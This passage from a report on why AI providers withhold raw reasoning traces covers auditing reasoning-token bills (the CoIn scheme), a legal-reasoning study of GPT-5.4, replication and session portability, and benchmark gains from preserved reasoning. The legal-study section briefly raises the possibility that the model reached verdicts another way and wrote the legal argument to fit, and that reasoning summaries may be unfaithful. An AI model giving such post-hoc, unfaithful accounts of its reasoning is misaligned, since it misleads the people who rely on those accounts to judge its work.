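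Customers who have the raw reasoning can count its tokens, but those who get only a summary have to trust the provider's count. *CoIn* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025) calls the possible abuse "token count inflation". A provider could report a higher number, or add filler to the hidden trace and charge for it. The paper cites a test of OpenAI's o3 that used 111 million tokens and cost $66,772. Padding of 5% would have accounted for more than $3,300 of that.

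Their proposed system, CoIn, has two checks. The first is meant to catch a false number:

1. The provider converts every reasoning token into a fingerprint, a list of numbers that represents the token and the passage around it. An outside auditor chooses the program that does this.
2. The provider turns each fingerprint into a short code called a hash. It combines the hashes in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, and so on until one hash is left. It gives this final hash, called the root, to the auditor.
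3. The customer picks some tokens at random, and the auditor asks the provider for their fingerprints and the other hashes needed to recalculate the root.
4. If the result matches the root, those fingerprints were in the set that the provider committed to at the start.

The provider would pad the structure for the 312 tokens in Anthropic's sample to 512 places, the next power of two. The auditor would need nine other hashes to check any one token, and would never see most of the trace.

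This proves that the provider has a fingerprint for each token the customer picks, but not that the model needed those tokens or even wrote them. The second check therefore looks for filler. Two small neural networks score how well the chosen tokens fit the surrounding passage and how well that passage fits the answer. A low score suggests that someone inserted irrelevant text.

Sun and colleagues tested CoIn on data derived from DeepSeek-R1, whose traces are public, and detected inflation up to 94.7% of the time. When only 10% of the tokens were fake, the detection rate was 40.1%. If audit results were independent, a customer who audited five bills padded this much would catch the provider at least once about 92% of the time. But an honest provider would also fail some audits by chance, so one failure would not prove fraud. The system also could not catch a provider that trained its model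 to reason at unnecessary length, because all of that reasoning would be real.

CoIn also needs the provider's cooperation. *Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation* (2025) proposes estimating the length of the hidden reasoning without the provider's help. This could show that a provider's bills look suspiciously high over many requests, but it would be weak evidence about any single bill because reasoning length varies so much. In a 2026 study of court cases, GPT-5.4 used an average of 1,709 reasoning tokens per case under one set of instructions, with a standard deviation of 577.

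No provider appears to have announced using either method. Anthropic gives customers a count of the reasoning tokens in each response but doesn't describe any way for an outsider to verify that count.

The encryption flaw accidentally provided a way to check the reported token counts. Panfilov and colleagues recovered text for 120 programming problems, and its length closely matched the reported count for most inputs. They assumed that the counts were correct and used them to test the recovery. But if the providers had inflated the counts, the recovered text should have been consistently too short. The match therefore suggests that the counts were accurate, although it doesn't rule out filler inside the traces.

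### Studying and repeating a model's reasoning

The court case study shows what researchers lose when they get a summary. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.4 the facts of freedom-of-expression cases from the European Court of Human Rights and asked it to write a legal assessment and predict whether the court had found a violation. Law students and other language models then graded the assessments from 22 cases.

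The researchers tried three sets of instructions. The reasoning summary was empty in 50% of cases with minimal guidance, 20% with a legal expert's step-by-step method, and 7% with a method that the model took from the court's guide. The model always reasoned at length, with averages from 1,709 to 3,550 tokens.

Raina and colleagues graded only the assessment in the answer, not the summaries, because a summary is at most a compressed and possibly unfaithful version of the reasoning. The expert's method produced more comprehensive assessments but no more accurate predictions. With it, 77% were correct, compared with 82% under minimal guidance, a difference of one case. One possible explanation is that the model reached its verdict in some other way and wrote the legal argument to fit. A raw trace might have offered some evidence on this, though traces can omit what determined an answer.

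The researchers also compared the hidden reasoning to a student's rough notes or a court's private deliberations, so they might not have graded it even if they could have read it. But with an open-weight model, they or anyone who doubted their result could have decided whether to grade the reasoning.

Withdrawing reasoning traces can also prevent others from replicating published research. By the time the s1 researchers published, Google's API no longer returned the kind of Gemini traces they had trained on. Others could reuse the s1 dataset but could not collect a new one through the API to check the result.

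### Moving a session to another provider

Programmers often want to change models mid-task. *Cross-Agent Session Portability* (2026) lists three common reasons: they reach the usage limit of one subscription, they want to compare providers on the same task, or the first model is stuck and another might get further. The article describes two free tools, continues and casr, that convert a saved session so that another coding assistant can pick it up, with 16 to choose from.

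Tools of this kind can carry over messages, files and results, but not encrypted reasoning, which only the original provider can decrypt. Mozilla AI argues in *How Frontier Labs Are Building Subtle Developer Lock-In* that a plain-text handover only reconstructs the model's reasoning. It has an interest in this argument because it is building a tool that gives developers control over their session data.

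Some evidence suggests that losing the reasoning hurts a model's performance. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a test on the same kind of puzzle games that ARC Prize analysed. One setting let GPT-5.6 Sol keep its reasoning between moves, and the other shortened the conversation when it grew too long. With both settings on, the score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model used a sixth as many output tokens. The Decoder points out that OpenAI did not use the official test environment.

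GPT-6 Astra shows a similar gap in tests by ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7% when it could carry forward only notes it chose to keep, and 99.9%, at lower cost, when the software preserved its hidden reasoning and shortened long conversations.

A model that takes over from another provider's model has only something like the notes to work from. But both tests changed two things at once, so they do not show how much of the improvement came from the reasoning. Both also had a model read its own reasoning, and another company's model might benefit less from the same text, even if the customer could paste it in.

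Customers can lose a model's reasoning even when they stay with the same provider. In *Codex App*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a user of the company's programming assistant had reached a usage limit and switched from a ChatGPT login to an API key. The session could not resume because its encrypted reasoning belonged to a different organisation in OpenAI's system. Starting again with pasted text lost too much of the long conversation. If the reasoning had been readable, the user could at least have copied it too.

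### Does convenience explain the withdrawals?

Developers didn't need to withdraw raw traces to make their products more convenient. They could have hidden the traces by default and left a setting for people who wanted the full text. Most users would then see a summary or nothing, and the programmers who complained would still have their traces. Even if Google's Logan Kilpatrick was right that very few Gemini app users read the thoughts, that is only a reason to hide them until someone asks.

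Such a setting would be fairly easy to build because the server already has the text. Google's API had an optional setting for raw thoughts until January 2025. Anthropic already lets customers change what they see of the reasoning, and used to offer full traces through its sales team.

A raw setting would have some drawbacks for the developer. Programmers might write software that depends on the style of the traces and complain when a new model reasons differently. Support staff would have to answer questions about strange passages. But a warning that the text may change would deal with much of this, and Anthropic was willing to break some customers' software when it introduced preserved thinking. DeepSeek and Alibaba seem to manage with raw traces on by default.

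Convenience therefore explains why the default is a summary or an empty field, but not why customers can't switch to the raw text.
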